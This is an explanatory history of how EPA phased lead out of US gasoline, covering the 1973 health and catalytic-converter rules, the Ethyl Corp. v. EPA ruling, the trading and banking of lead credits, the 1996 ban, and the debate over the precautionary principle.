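# The US phasedown of leaded gasoline, 1973–1996, and Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

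## Lead in gasoline and the two rules of 1973

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, phased down leaded gasoline through a series of federal rules that first reduced the use of lead in motor gasoline and then, by 1996, ended it. Refiners had added lead since 1923 because it let engines run at higher compression. The lead left the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. According to EPA's later account in the Federal Register (1996), the government's daily journal of rules, the agency wanted to secure unleaded fuel for cars with catalytic converters, which lead disables, and to protect the health of people in cities, especially children. Each purpose had its own clause in the Clean Air Act, its own rule in 1973 and its own lawsuit. The suit over health, Ethyl Corp. v. EPA, is the famous one, because in 1976 a federal appeals court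 upheld the rule although nobody had proved that lead from exhaust was harming the public.

### Knock, octane and the inquiry of 1925

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses fuel and air before a spark lights the mixture. Tighter compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it also makes part of the mixture more likely to ignite by itself before the flame reaches it. This self-ignition, called knock, makes a rattling sound, reduces power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. According to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive, researchers at General Motors found on 9 December 1921 that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. The product went on sale in February 1923.

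Lead was attractive because it was cheap, with a penny's worth treating a gallon. Ethyl alcohol, blended at 10 to 20 percent, also raised octane, and General Motors' own researchers knew this, regardless of what they told the public. The Environmental Law Reporter (1975) gives two further reasons refiners had for keeping lead half a century later. It reduced the crude oil they needed to reach a given octane, and it let them make several grades with little equipment.

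In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within a week from lead poisoning, some of them after hallucinations and violent delirium. The Surgeon General called a one-day conference for May 1925. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, interpret it as a dispute over who bore the burden of proof. A physician who had treated the workers wanted the fuel off the market until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died.

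A committee of medical experts then spent seven months studying 252 drivers and garage and factory workers, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause poisoning that such a short study could not detect, and it asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for the studies. Needleman, whose own work on children the industry later attacked, is not a neutral source on this, but Kovarik gives much the same account of the funding.

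Robert Kehoe, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, was the leading figure in those studies. He held that lead is natural to the body, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. On that theory, critics had to find members of the public who were visibly sick. But Kehoe's evidence was flawed because his "unexposed" comparison groups, first workers in the same plant and later villagers outside Mexico City, also carried lead, and he took their levels to be natural.

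Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure minute amounts of lead while dating the Earth, attacked this reasoning in a 1965 paper. He argued that a typical level of lead was not necessarily natural or harmless. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as pre-industrial people. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication so that others could demolish it, and in 1966 he told a Senate hearing that leaded gasoline was no present hazard. Patterson had shown that people were contaminated, but not that typical lead levels made them ill, and that question was still open when EPA took up the matter.

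### Three sources and one measurement

Doctors measured lead exposure by the blood lead level, the micrograms of lead in 100 grams (or in a decilitre) of blood. Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) gives a range of 10 to 40 even for people who breathed almost no lead. There was little dispute about the highest levels. The Public Health Service considered 80 unequivocal poisoning and thought that 50 to 79 justified immediate evaluation. Kehoe expected symptoms in children at 60, and some patients, particularly anaemic ones, fell ill at 50 to 60. The Public Health Service regarded 40 only as a sign of undue absorption, past or present, in older children and adults, and EPA thought it "prudent" to prevent anything higher. The dispute over gasoline was therefore largely about people whom a doctor of the time would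 not have called sick.

Food was the largest source of lead for most people. Adults took in 200 to 300 micrograms a day this way and absorbed about a tenth of it, while children might absorb half of what they ate. Old paint was the main cause of severe poisoning in small children, who ate the flakes in run-down housing. The third source was the air, where about 90 percent of the lead came from cars. Everyone inhaled this lead, and small children also swallowed what had settled on the ground.

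Measuring the total lead in someone's blood does not show how much came from food and how much from car exhaust. Diets also vary enough to hide the effect of the air, and none of the population studies available to EPA had measured what people ate. In the Seven Cities Study, on which the industry relied heavily, New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. EPA answered in the Federal Register of 6 December 1973 that comparisons within one metropolitan area were fairer than comparisons between cities, and in those comparisons urban residents consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban ones. In chamber experiments, volunteers' blood lead rose when they breathed air with slightly more than 3 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Preliminary isotope work suggested that air with 2 micrograms per cubic metre could supply up to a third of a person's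 total exposure. Together, these findings are decent evidence that exhaust added to the lead in people's blood, though nobody knew how much it added for any particular child.

### Two grounds in one statute

Section 211 of the Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1970, let EPA control a fuel additive on either of two grounds.

| | Converter ground, 211(c)(1)(B) | Health ground, 211(c)(1)(A) |
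|---|---|---|
| Test | Emissions "will impair to a significant degree" a control device that is, or soon would be, in general use | Emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" |
| What EPA must consider first | Scientific and economic data, including a cost-benefit comparison of devices that need the fuel control with devices that do not | All relevant medical and scientific evidence, and other feasible ways of meeting emission standards |
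| Rule | 10 January 1973 | 6 December 1973 |
| Lawsuit | Amoco Oil v. EPA (1974) | Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976) |

Protecting catalytic converters was the easier of the two grounds for regulating lead. A converter passes exhaust over a thin layer of platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust coats the surface where this reaction happens. Car makers were counting on converters to meet the 90 percent emissions cuts that Congress had required for new cars, so those cars needed unleaded gasoline.

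EPA's rule, published in the Federal Register on 10 January 1973, required every station that sold 200,000 gallons or more a year to offer at least one unleaded grade after 1 July 1974. "Unleaded" meant at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded fuel could contain up to 4 grams. The limit could not be zero because years of leaded deliveries had left deposits in the pipes and tanks. Most car makers had at first wanted a limit of 0.03 grams or less, and the oil industry had wanted 0.07. EPA expected a limit of 0.05 to produce an average of 0.03. The agency also set size limits so that nozzles for leaded gasoline would not fit cars with catalytic converters. Leaded nozzles had to be at least 0.930 inches across and unleaded nozzles at most 0.840, and the filler inlets of these cars could be no wider than 0.910.

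Oil companies challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974). They objected to the 0.05 limit, the duty to sell unleaded fuel, refiners' liability for mistakes at the pump, and the lack of detailed findings and an environmental impact statement. The court upheld the rule except for parts of the liability provisions. The companies did not deny that lead disables a converter. Wright, who also wrote this opinion, could treat that as a question of fact because engineers can run an engine on leaded fuel and measure how well the converter still works. Congress had written the clause on converters accordingly, requiring a cost-benefit comparison and, if a manufacturer asked for them, published findings. Wright wrote that much of the rest of rule-making consists of "projections from imperfect data" and "differing assessments of possible risks",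 for which he did not expect the findings of fact that a trial produces. Nearly all the disputed questions about regulating lead on health grounds are of this kind.

### The health rule and its three documents

Two junior employees, David Hanson and Kenneth Bridbord, did most of the work on the health rule. Hanson was just out of graduate school, and Bridbord was a young physician whom EPA first called in because it needed a doctor for a press conference. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) is their memoir of the work. They are defending what they did, but the dates and documents in it largely match the court's.

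In February 1972, EPA proposed to cut the lead in leaded gasoline to 1.25 grams per gallon by 1977, to keep lead in the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, a level commonly exceeded in cities. EPA based its initial argument on *Health Hazards of Lead*, in which the agency physician Carl Shy pointed to changes in the body's production of heme, a component of blood, at blood lead levels above 40. From this and an existing regression equation linking blood lead to air lead, EPA concluded that air with more than 2 micrograms per cubic metre contributed to blood lead levels above 40.

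During public comment, industry witnesses called airborne lead a negligible source, and independent scientists, answering seven questions from Bridbord, also pointed to weaknesses in the equation. Bridbord dropped the threshold in a new paper of late 1972, *EPA's Position on the Health Effects of Airborne Lead*. EPA now thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to name a precise safe level in air. It argued instead that people carried too much lead in total, that exhaust added to the total through both the lungs and dust, and that gasoline was the easiest source to cut. On 10 January 1973, EPA proposed the rule again on that basis, with the timetable pushed back a year.

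This made the case less precise but stronger, because the rule no longer depended on one equation. For a similar reason, EPA did not base the rule on Patterson's work. The staff thought he was probably right, but they could not tie his findings to particular amounts of lead in gasoline, and they feared what would happen to the rule if the industry discredited him in court.

The last paper, *EPA's Position on the Health Implications of Airborne Lead*, came out in November 1973 and developed the argument about dust. Soil and dust held more lead near busy roads than farther away. Dust outside city homes was commonly 0.1 to 0.5 percent lead by weight, and federal rules at the time treated paint above 0.5 percent as a definite hazard to children. Toddlers put their hands in their mouths, and city children had so much lead on their fingers that it regularly spoiled finger-prick blood tests. The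 children who lived nearest a smelter in El Paso had the highest blood lead levels in the area, and dust was a probable cause. Critics replied that smelter dust differs from exhaust in particle size and chemistry, and that paint caused most clinical poisoning. EPA conceded the point about paint and also admitted in the Federal Register that "not all links in the argument have been established beyond dispute".

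### Opposition in Washington

Some of the strongest resistance came from other parts of the government. Elliot Richardson, secretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote to a senator that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from burned gasoline harmed the general public. Bridbord and Hanson attributed his department's hostility partly to rivalry with EPA, which had taken over many of its staff and some of its duties, and partly to a sincere fear that a campaign against gasoline would draw money and attention away from lead paint. The departments of Transportation and Commerce also opposed the proposal at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office reviewing it. Bridbord and Hanson wrote that the rule would have stalled there without the support of the office's deputy director, John Sawhill.

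EPA also lacked the support of the National Academy of Sciences. The agency had commissioned an independent assessment of airborne lead from the Academy, but several panel members, consultants and contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries or had received money from them. EPA declined to base its health case on the 1972 assessment, and the industry used the report to tell the public that there was no health concern. But in 1976 the D.C. Circuit cited the panel's measurements of lead in city street dust in EPA's favour. The dust averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead at residential sites and 2,413 at commercial ones, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200.

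The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, broke the deadlock by suing in the appeals court to make EPA decide, and in late October 1973 the judges gave the agency 30 days. EPA announced the rule on 28 November and published it on 6 December. The published preamble set limits of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon in 1975, 1.4 in 1976, 1.0 in 1978 and 0.5 in 1979, with no figure for 1977. The limits applied to the average across all the gasoline a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. The press release gives a different series, ending at 0.6 in 1978, but the court's account agrees with the published end point of 0.5. EPA aimed to cut the use of lead by 60 to 65 percent from its 1971 level.

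In that press release, EPA (1973) estimated that the oil industry would pay up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon, and that demand for crude oil in 1980 would be 0.4 percent higher. Oil was a sensitive subject at the time because the Arab embargo was on and drivers were queuing for fuel. A full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* on 2 December compared removing lead to dumping a million barrels of oil a day, whereas EPA's own figure, according to Needleman and Gee, was 30,000 barrels.

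### Why converters were not enough

One nonmedical objection to the health rule was that it would add only cost and litigation, because if every new car needed unleaded fuel, leaded gasoline would disappear as the old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson give three replies. Old cars last for years, and a health rule would cut their lead emissions in the meantime. The rule would also still limit lead if someone invented an engine that met the emission standards on leaded fuel, as might happen. Finally, a finding about health could influence countries that did not require converters.

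The point about old cars was sound, because in 1976, when most new models had converters, about 90 percent of the gasoline made in the United States still contained lead. The insurance argument was reasonable in 1973, though it sounds far-fetched now. In April of that year EPA had postponed the full emission standards for 1975 cars, and it judged that manufacturers could meet the interim standards outside California on most models without a catalyst. Ford's president expected to fit converters to only about 15 percent of the company's production for the other 49 states. Influence abroad, by contrast, looks more like a benefit seen afterwards than a ground for regulation under the Clean Air Act.

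Ethyl, three other makers of lead additives and a refiners' association sued. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that EPA had shown only a risk. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and held that a significant risk of harm was enough.

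## Lead limits, tradable credits and the ban

EPA suspended enforcement of the health rule in February 1975, while the suit was pending, and lifted the suspension in 1976 after the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. It then postponed the limits again. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, date the first limits that took effect to October 1979, almost five years after the schedule set in 1973 was due to start. Even then, a large refinery that raised its output of unleaded gasoline by 6 percent could use 0.8 grams of lead per gallon instead of 0.5 for another year. In 1977 Congress had given small refineries, about 60 percent of the total, looser limits until October 1982. These limits ranged from 0.8 grams per gallon to 2.65 for the smallest plants, which often lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead.

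| From | Limit for large refineries, in grams per gallon | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 (0.8 with the 6 percent increase) | All gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded gasoline only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| January 1996 | No lead additives in highway fuel | Not applicable |

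### The plan to relax the limits

In 1981 the new Reagan administration set up a Task Force on Regulatory Relief, and EPA considered loosening the lead limits as part of that effort. Small refiners complained that they could not meet their deadline. The makers of lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was disappearing from gasoline anyway. In February 1982 EPA asked for comments on relaxing the 0.5-gram limit for all refineries or only small ones, but eight months later it issued a stricter rule.

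New evidence about blood lead did much to change EPA's course. Between 1976 and 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey examined a nationally representative sample of 9,832 Americans (Pirkle, Brody and colleagues, 1994). Annest and colleagues published the trend in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983, but EPA had received the figures the year before. The D.C. Circuit reported them in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). Over the survey period, refiners' use of lead fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000, and the average blood lead level fell almost in parallel, from 16 micrograms per decilitre to less than 10. Among children under six, the share with 30 micrograms or more fell from 4.65 percent in the first half of the survey to 2.07 percent in the second.

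The survey tested different people at different times, so a change in who was tested could have produced a false trend. Vernon Houk of the Centers for Disease Control told EPA that neither laboratory error nor the mix of ages, races, incomes and regions explained the fall. Lead in food and paint, which might also have explained it, had not dropped sharply. Other studies also found that blood lead peaked every summer, when gasoline use peaks, while lead from food and paint does not vary this way. The front yards of city homes contained two to three times as much lead as the back yards. In 1973 EPA had been unable to say how much of the lead in anyone's blood came from exhaust, and these findings were much better evidence that a lot of it did.

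All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that commented on the February notice opposed relaxing the limit. The oil industry was split. Several large refiners had already paid for equipment that replaced lead and saw that the exemptions now mainly helped their smaller competitors. When a group of small refiners sued, Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon went to court on EPA's side. The judges upheld the new limit and wrote that the health evidence "would justify EPA in banning lead from gasoline entirely".

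### Why the averaging base matters

EPA's October 1982 rule limited lead to 1.1 grams per gallon, averaged over only the leaded gasoline a refinery made (a leaded-gallon average). This was stricter than the old limit of 0.5 grams, which was averaged over all the refinery's gasoline, including unleaded (a total pool average).

Under a total pool average of 0.5 grams per gallon, each unleaded gallon lets a refinery add another half gram of lead to its leaded gasoline. If half of its sales are unleaded, its leaded gasoline may average 1.0 gram per gallon, and if three quarters are, 2.0 grams. The permitted total stays the same while the number of cars that can burn leaded fuel shrinks. EPA had chosen the total pool average in the 1970s to reward refiners for making unleaded gasoline, but by 1982 unleaded gasoline was well established.

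Slightly less than half of all gasoline was still leaded in 1982, so the two limits at first allowed about the same amount of lead (0.5 divided by 0.45 is 1.1). The amounts diverged as old cars left the road. EPA forecast that refiners would use 16.2 billion grams in 1990 under the new limit, compared with 38.8 billion under the old one. The initial equivalence is also the best available explanation for why EPA chose 1.1. The D.C. Circuit complained that EPA had not estimated blood lead levels under any other limit and called the agency "sloppy", but it accepted 1.1 as a reasonable balance between health and cost.

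### Trading from 1982

Trading in lead credits began under the same rule. A refinery that used less lead in a calendar quarter than its limit allowed could transfer the unused grams to another refinery at whatever price the two agreed on. Both refineries reported the transfer to EPA.

Suppose one refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon. The limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows it 110 million grams. It uses 80 million, so it can sell credits for the other 30 million. A second refinery, with older equipment, makes 60 million gallons at 1.6 grams per gallon. It exceeds the limit by half a gram per gallon, or 30 million grams, and buys the first refinery's credits to cover the excess. Together they use 176 million grams in 160 million gallons, an average of 1.1. Credits usually cost less than a cent per gram in those years, so the second refinery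 would have paid under $300,000, or less than half a cent per gallon.

Nobody knew beforehand whether refiners would trade credits. EPA had given small refineries an interim limit of 1.9 grams that took effect three days after it issued the rule, and it expected them to comply by buying credits. The court struck down that limit because EPA had not given the refiners proper notice and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, had little evidence that an untested market would develop fast enough. The judges found the prediction of a working market reasonable for the permanent limit, which small refineries had to meet from July 1983, because refiners already bought and sold high-octane components among themselves and the industry was competitive.

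Trading in pollution rights can concentrate pollution in one place, but this was a minor concern with lead credits because a refinery's location has little effect on where drivers burn its gasoline.

### The limits of 1985 and what they were worth

Lead use declined more slowly than EPA had expected. In March 1985, the agency projected that lead use in 1988 would total 35.7 billion grams, 67 percent above its 1982 forecast (EPA 1985). Sixteen percent of the vehicles that required unleaded gasoline were running on leaded, and EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) lists this fuel switching among the main reasons for the new limits. Leaded gasoline was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, but the real difference in cost was less than 2 cents. EPA attributed the rest to marketing.

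The agency therefore lowered the limit on average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline starting in July 1985, and to 0.1 grams starting in January 1986. The results of its analysis for 1986, in 1983 dollars, are below.

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial education | 600 |
| Less of the other pollutants in exhaust | 222 |
| Car maintenance and fuel economy | 1,101 |
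| Blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Cost of extra refining | 608 |

Excluding any effect on blood pressure, the benefits came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. Lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, and the savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the cost. EPA's figure for children covered only about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling for each child whose blood lead would otherwise have passed 25 micrograms per deciliter. It left out any harm to children below that level.

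Lower blood pressure added over $5 billion to the estimated benefits, mostly from the 5,134 deaths EPA expected the rule to prevent that year. This was the largest benefit and the least settled, since the agency was still asking for comments on the link between lead and blood pressure when it announced the limits. The limits would have been worth adopting even without the blood pressure benefits.

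### Banking in 1985

Many refineries could not install new equipment by January 1986, so EPA let them bank credits. Suppose a refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in late 1985 with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon, under the limit of 0.5. It banks 20 million grams. When the limit drops to 0.1 in 1986, it can make another 100 million gallons of the same fuel by drawing 0.2 grams per gallon from its account. Total lead use is the same as if the refinery had used exactly the limit in both periods, but refiners save money because each gram of lead raises octane more in fuel that contains little of it.

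Newell and Rogers give conflicting end dates for the scheme. The banking rule in the Federal Register (1985) settles them:

- Ordinary trading of current credits ended on 31 December 1985.
- Refineries could earn credits for banking only during 1985.
- They could use or sell banked credits until 31 December 1987.

From 1988 each refinery had to meet the limit of 0.1 by itself.

EPA closed the market early to protect old engines. In cars designed for leaded fuel, lead cushioned the seats on which the exhaust valves close, and EPA believed these engines needed about 0.1 grams of lead per gallon. Continued trading would have paid refiners to make "leaded" gasoline with almost no lead in it. For the same reason, a refinery earned no credit for going below 0.1 grams.

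The rule also denied California refiners credit for cuts that their state already required. California had a limit of 0.8 grams, so in early 1985 its refiners could bank credits only for reductions below 0.8, while refiners elsewhere could bank them for reductions below 1.1. The California refiners called this a penalty for their state's leadership. EPA replied that the extra credits would add about 600 metric tons of lead nationally in 1986 and 1987. The D.C. Circuit upheld the restriction in *Union Oil Co. of Cal. v. EPA* (1987).

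An environmental group objected that EPA was giving credit for lead that refiners had saved since 1 January, three months before the final rule. *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, shows deposits of 3.4 billion grams in the first quarter alone. EPA answered that refiners had little time before the limit of 0.1 took effect and that first-quarter credits would give them more flexibility in meeting it. One refiner supported the early start because it had begun cutting its lead when EPA proposed banking.

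### How well the market worked

Refiners used the market heavily. Traded credits made up about 7 percent of all lead in the third quarter of 1983 and over 50 percent in the second quarter of 1987. On balance, credits moved from large refineries to small ones, as one would expect if large plants could replace lead more cheaply. Their price rose from under a cent per gram to between 2 and 5 cents once refiners could save credits for the stricter limits ahead. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the 9.1 billion in EPA's highest forecast.

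EPA had estimated that banking 9.1 billion grams would save $226 million, up to a fifth of the cost of the 0.1 limit. Newell and Rogers think the real saving was larger, and cite an estimate by the economists Hahn and Hester that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Trading almost certainly saved money, since refiners had no reason to trade at a loss. The size of the saving is less certain because EPA never collected full price data, and the estimate relies on scattered price reports.

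The market also attracted businesses EPA had not foreseen. A refinery's allowance grew with each gallon of leaded gasoline it made, and the rules counted anyone who added to the volume as a refinery. Large service stations began mixing alcohol into leaded fuel. Because alcohol contained no lead, adding ten gallons could earn eleven grams of credit at the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon. By the start of 1985, some 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and within a year there were about 600, alongside some 250 ordinary refineries. Newell and Rogers point out that alcohol may have been a cheap way to replace lead, so the blenders were not simply exploiting a loophole. But the blenders' reports were full of mistakes, and EPA had two part-time employees entering the data.

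GAO checked 374 reports from the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 132 of them, or 35 percent. Only 53 of those would have created false credits, totaling about 5 million grams, compared with the 5 billion grams refiners deposited that quarter. Fraud posed a greater risk. Employees at one company had overstated its production for four quarters in 1983 and 1984, which let it use about 300 million grams more lead than allowed. The company found the falsified figures itself and reported them. EPA had no routine way to verify production, and by June 1986 it had not acted against any banking violations because it had not yet written an enforcement policy.

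Enforcement then became much tougher. EPA had issued 71 notices of violation through 1986, with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. In 1987, after it began auditing refineries, it issued 17 more, with penalties of more than $54 million. Some refiners settled by giving up a total of about 150 million grams of credits. Violations declined as audits increased, but by then the market was about to close. A fixed allowance for each refinery, or a rule that only traditional refiners could trade, would have avoided much of this trouble.

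### Why the ban waited until 1996

EPA estimated in 1985 that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners another $149 million and bring between $193 million and $635 million in further benefits, including about 400 fewer deaths from heart disease. It held back because it worried that older engines needed lead to protect their valves. Farmers and members of Congress shared this worry, and in December 1985 Congress ordered EPA to report if the average lead content of leaded gasoline fell below 0.2 grams. EPA already had some information suggesting that engines might not need lead at all, so by delaying the ban it gave up some health benefits to be cautious on behalf of engine owners.

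The Clean Air Act also allowed EPA to ban an additive only after the Administrator published a finding that the ban would not lead to the use of another that was equally dangerous. Limits did not require this finding. Refiners replaced the last of the lead mainly by changing how they processed oil. Isomerization, which rearranges straight molecules into branched ones that resist knock, supplied about 40 percent of the missing octane. Other refining processes supplied most of another 30 percent, and additives such as MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) about a third. MTBE dissolves easily in water, and it later contaminated wells when fuel tanks leaked.

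In 1990 Congress banned the sale of leaded gasoline for highway vehicles after 31 December 1995. EPA interpreted the ban as allowing up to 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, provided that nobody had added it on purpose. According to EPA (1996), leaded fuel made up only 0.6 percent of gasoline sales in 1995, the last year before the ban took effect, and lead use had fallen from about 200,000 tons a year in 1973 to less than 2,000. The ban did not cover fuel for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment or boats. EPA did not formally find that lead from aircraft fuel endangers health until 2023.

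### How much the limits contributed

The refinery limits accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons, according to an internal EPA study that Newell and Rogers cite. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel. The limits mainly sped up the decline, so lead use in 1981 was already as low as new cars alone would have made it by about 1987.

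Regulation also caused that change, through the emission standards and the converter rule. The converter rule therefore probably removed more lead than the health rule did. It must also explain much of the fall in blood lead between 1976 and 1980, because most of that fall came before the refinery limits took effect. The survey is still good evidence that lead from exhaust was getting into people's blood, whatever the reason lead use fell.

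Blood lead kept falling for decades. Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95%*, a summary of the national surveys, gives averages for children aged one to five of 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 and 0.83 in 2011–2016. Gasoline cannot account for all of this decline. Clinical Edge's *Decreasing Blood Lead Levels in Americans* reports that the average for the whole population fell by about half between 1999 and 2014, from 1.65 to 0.84, though highway fuel had contained no added lead since 1996. Old exhaust lead in soil and dust may have played a part in this later decline, along with cuts in other sources.

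## How far the case is a model for acting before harm is certain

Blood lead fell along with the lead in gasoline, so EPA's judgment of 1973 now looks right. Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, calls the decision that upheld it a landmark of precaution. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof, but people use the name for at least three different claims:

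- Uncertainty does not forbid regulation. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, 178 countries agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The American delegation insisted on the word "cost-effective".
- Uncertainty requires regulation. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics drafted in 1998, holds that governments should take precautions against a threat even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.
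- The maker must prove safety. American law applies this rule to new drugs and pesticides, but not to most chemicals.

Ethyl Corp. v. EPA supports only the claim that regulators may act before harm is certain. The Clean Air Act provided that EPA "may" control a dangerous additive, and the court held that EPA could do so on evidence of a significant risk, without step-by-step proof of harm. The environmentalists' 1973 lawsuit had forced the agency to decide whether to limit lead, but no judge ordered it to do so. EPA had to justify the rule, with a record of 10,000 pages, while the Ethyl Corporation did not have to show that its product was safe. EPA won by five votes to four.

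A duty to prove safety can also protect products already on sale. In 1966 a senator asked Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, about replacing lead with something non-toxic. Kehoe answered that any substitute would first need extensive study, because "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment".

### A known poison in use for fifty years

Percival argues that American environmental law promises prevention but usually reacts after damage has occurred. Lead is a good example. Benjamin Franklin described the sources of lead poisoning in 1786. In December 1922, weeks before leaded gasoline went on sale, the Surgeon General asked its makers whether small daily doses might build up in the public. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered that the additive reduced engine knock, replied that the average busy street would probably have too little lead to detect. In 1958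 the industry wanted to raise the concentration of lead in gasoline by a third. A Public Health Service committee saw no hazard, although it had not tried to find out how much lead the existing concentration had added to the air.

Even the later successes owed something to luck. According to Al Alm, then EPA's deputy administrator, the deep cut of 1985 began when someone at a meeting in his office happened to ask why the agency allowed any lead in gasoline at all.

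The health rule was therefore precautionary in a narrow sense. EPA acted before anyone had proved that exhaust was making the public ill, but half a century after the government could have kept the additive off the market. Judge Wilkey, who dissented in Ethyl, argued that fifty years of use should have produced evidence of any harm. His argument is weak because independent researchers had not spent those years looking for it.

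Percival's example of real precaution is the response to chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1978 American regulators banned most aerosol uses based on this theory. The ban was easy to adopt because worried shoppers had already cut the market for sprays by two thirds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a less clear example of precaution because scientists had by then found a hole in the ozone layer.

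### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, is among the precautionary principle's best-known critics. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts weak versions, "to which no reasonable person could object". He objects to strong versions because regulation can also cause harm, by depriving people of a product's benefits or pushing them towards a worse substitute. A rule against every step that might cause harm would therefore forbid both the product and its regulation, and so give no guidance. Sunstein also thinks the public fears some immediate dangers more than larger statistical ones, so he would rather have regulators compare costs and benefits.

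The phasedown itself gives Sunstein an example. McGarity's *MTBE* counts the decision to phase out lead among five points at which a different choice could have prevented or greatly reduced the contamination of wells by the gasoline additive MTBE. Sunstein's objection identifies a gap in the law, because EPA did not have to assess substitutes before limiting lead.

Percival replies that critics attack a version of the principle that no regulator has adopted. Under the Rio wording, governments lose one excuse for delay but still decide how cautious to be. He adds that regulation can have unplanned benefits as well as unplanned risks. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, also reduced deaths from accidents and suicide. Percival represented an environmental group in EPA's asbestos rulemaking, so he is not a neutral observer. But Sunstein concedes part of the point, because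 he thinks something like precaution makes sense for catastrophic risks whose costs and benefits nobody can estimate.

The lead phasedown shows both the value and the limits of cost-benefit analysis. EPA's 1985 analysis overwhelmingly supported deeper cuts. Percival argues that requiring the health rule to pass such an analysis in 1973 would have blocked it. He is probably right, because EPA could not yet measure how much exhaust contributed to people's lead exposure. The 1976–1980 blood survey supplied better evidence only because lead use was falling, mainly due to the rule requiring unleaded gasoline for cars with catalytic converters. A rule issued to protect converters thus helped produce the data that justified later cuts on health grounds.

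### The legal standard since 1976

In 1977 Congress replaced "will endanger" in the fuel clause with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", and used the same words for pollution from new vehicles and aircraft. The Supreme Court later described the change as Congress's approval of the Ethyl decision. Since then, EPA's power to act before harm occurs has rested on the statute's wording as well as on a closely divided appeals court decision.

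Other statutes demanded more before an agency could act. In 1980 the Supreme Court blocked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from cutting workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, to the lowest feasible level. The leading opinion required the agency to find first that the risk was significant and that its rule would appreciably reduce it. The agency could still rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to quantify the risk where the science did not allow it. The agency had first sought its benzene limit in 1977, but workers did not get it until 1987.

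In 1991 an appeals court went further and struck down EPA's asbestos phaseout because the agency had not analysed every milder alternative or the risks of substitutes. Percival calls this a reverse precautionary principle, because uncertainty about the remedy became a reason to leave a known danger unregulated.

The vehicle clause, by contrast, can require EPA to act, because it provides that EPA "shall" set standards for new-vehicle pollutants that, in its judgment, contribute to dangerous air pollution. EPA refused in 2003 to regulate greenhouse gases under this clause, partly because the science was still evolving. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to decide whether the gases contribute to climate change, or reasonably explain why it could not or would not. The clause can therefore require regulation when the danger is uncertain, but Congress created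 that duty, and it begins only once EPA has made an endangerment finding.

In December 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. States and industry groups sued, arguing among other things that the science was too uncertain. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, relying on Ethyl to conclude that EPA need not prove each step from cause to effect.

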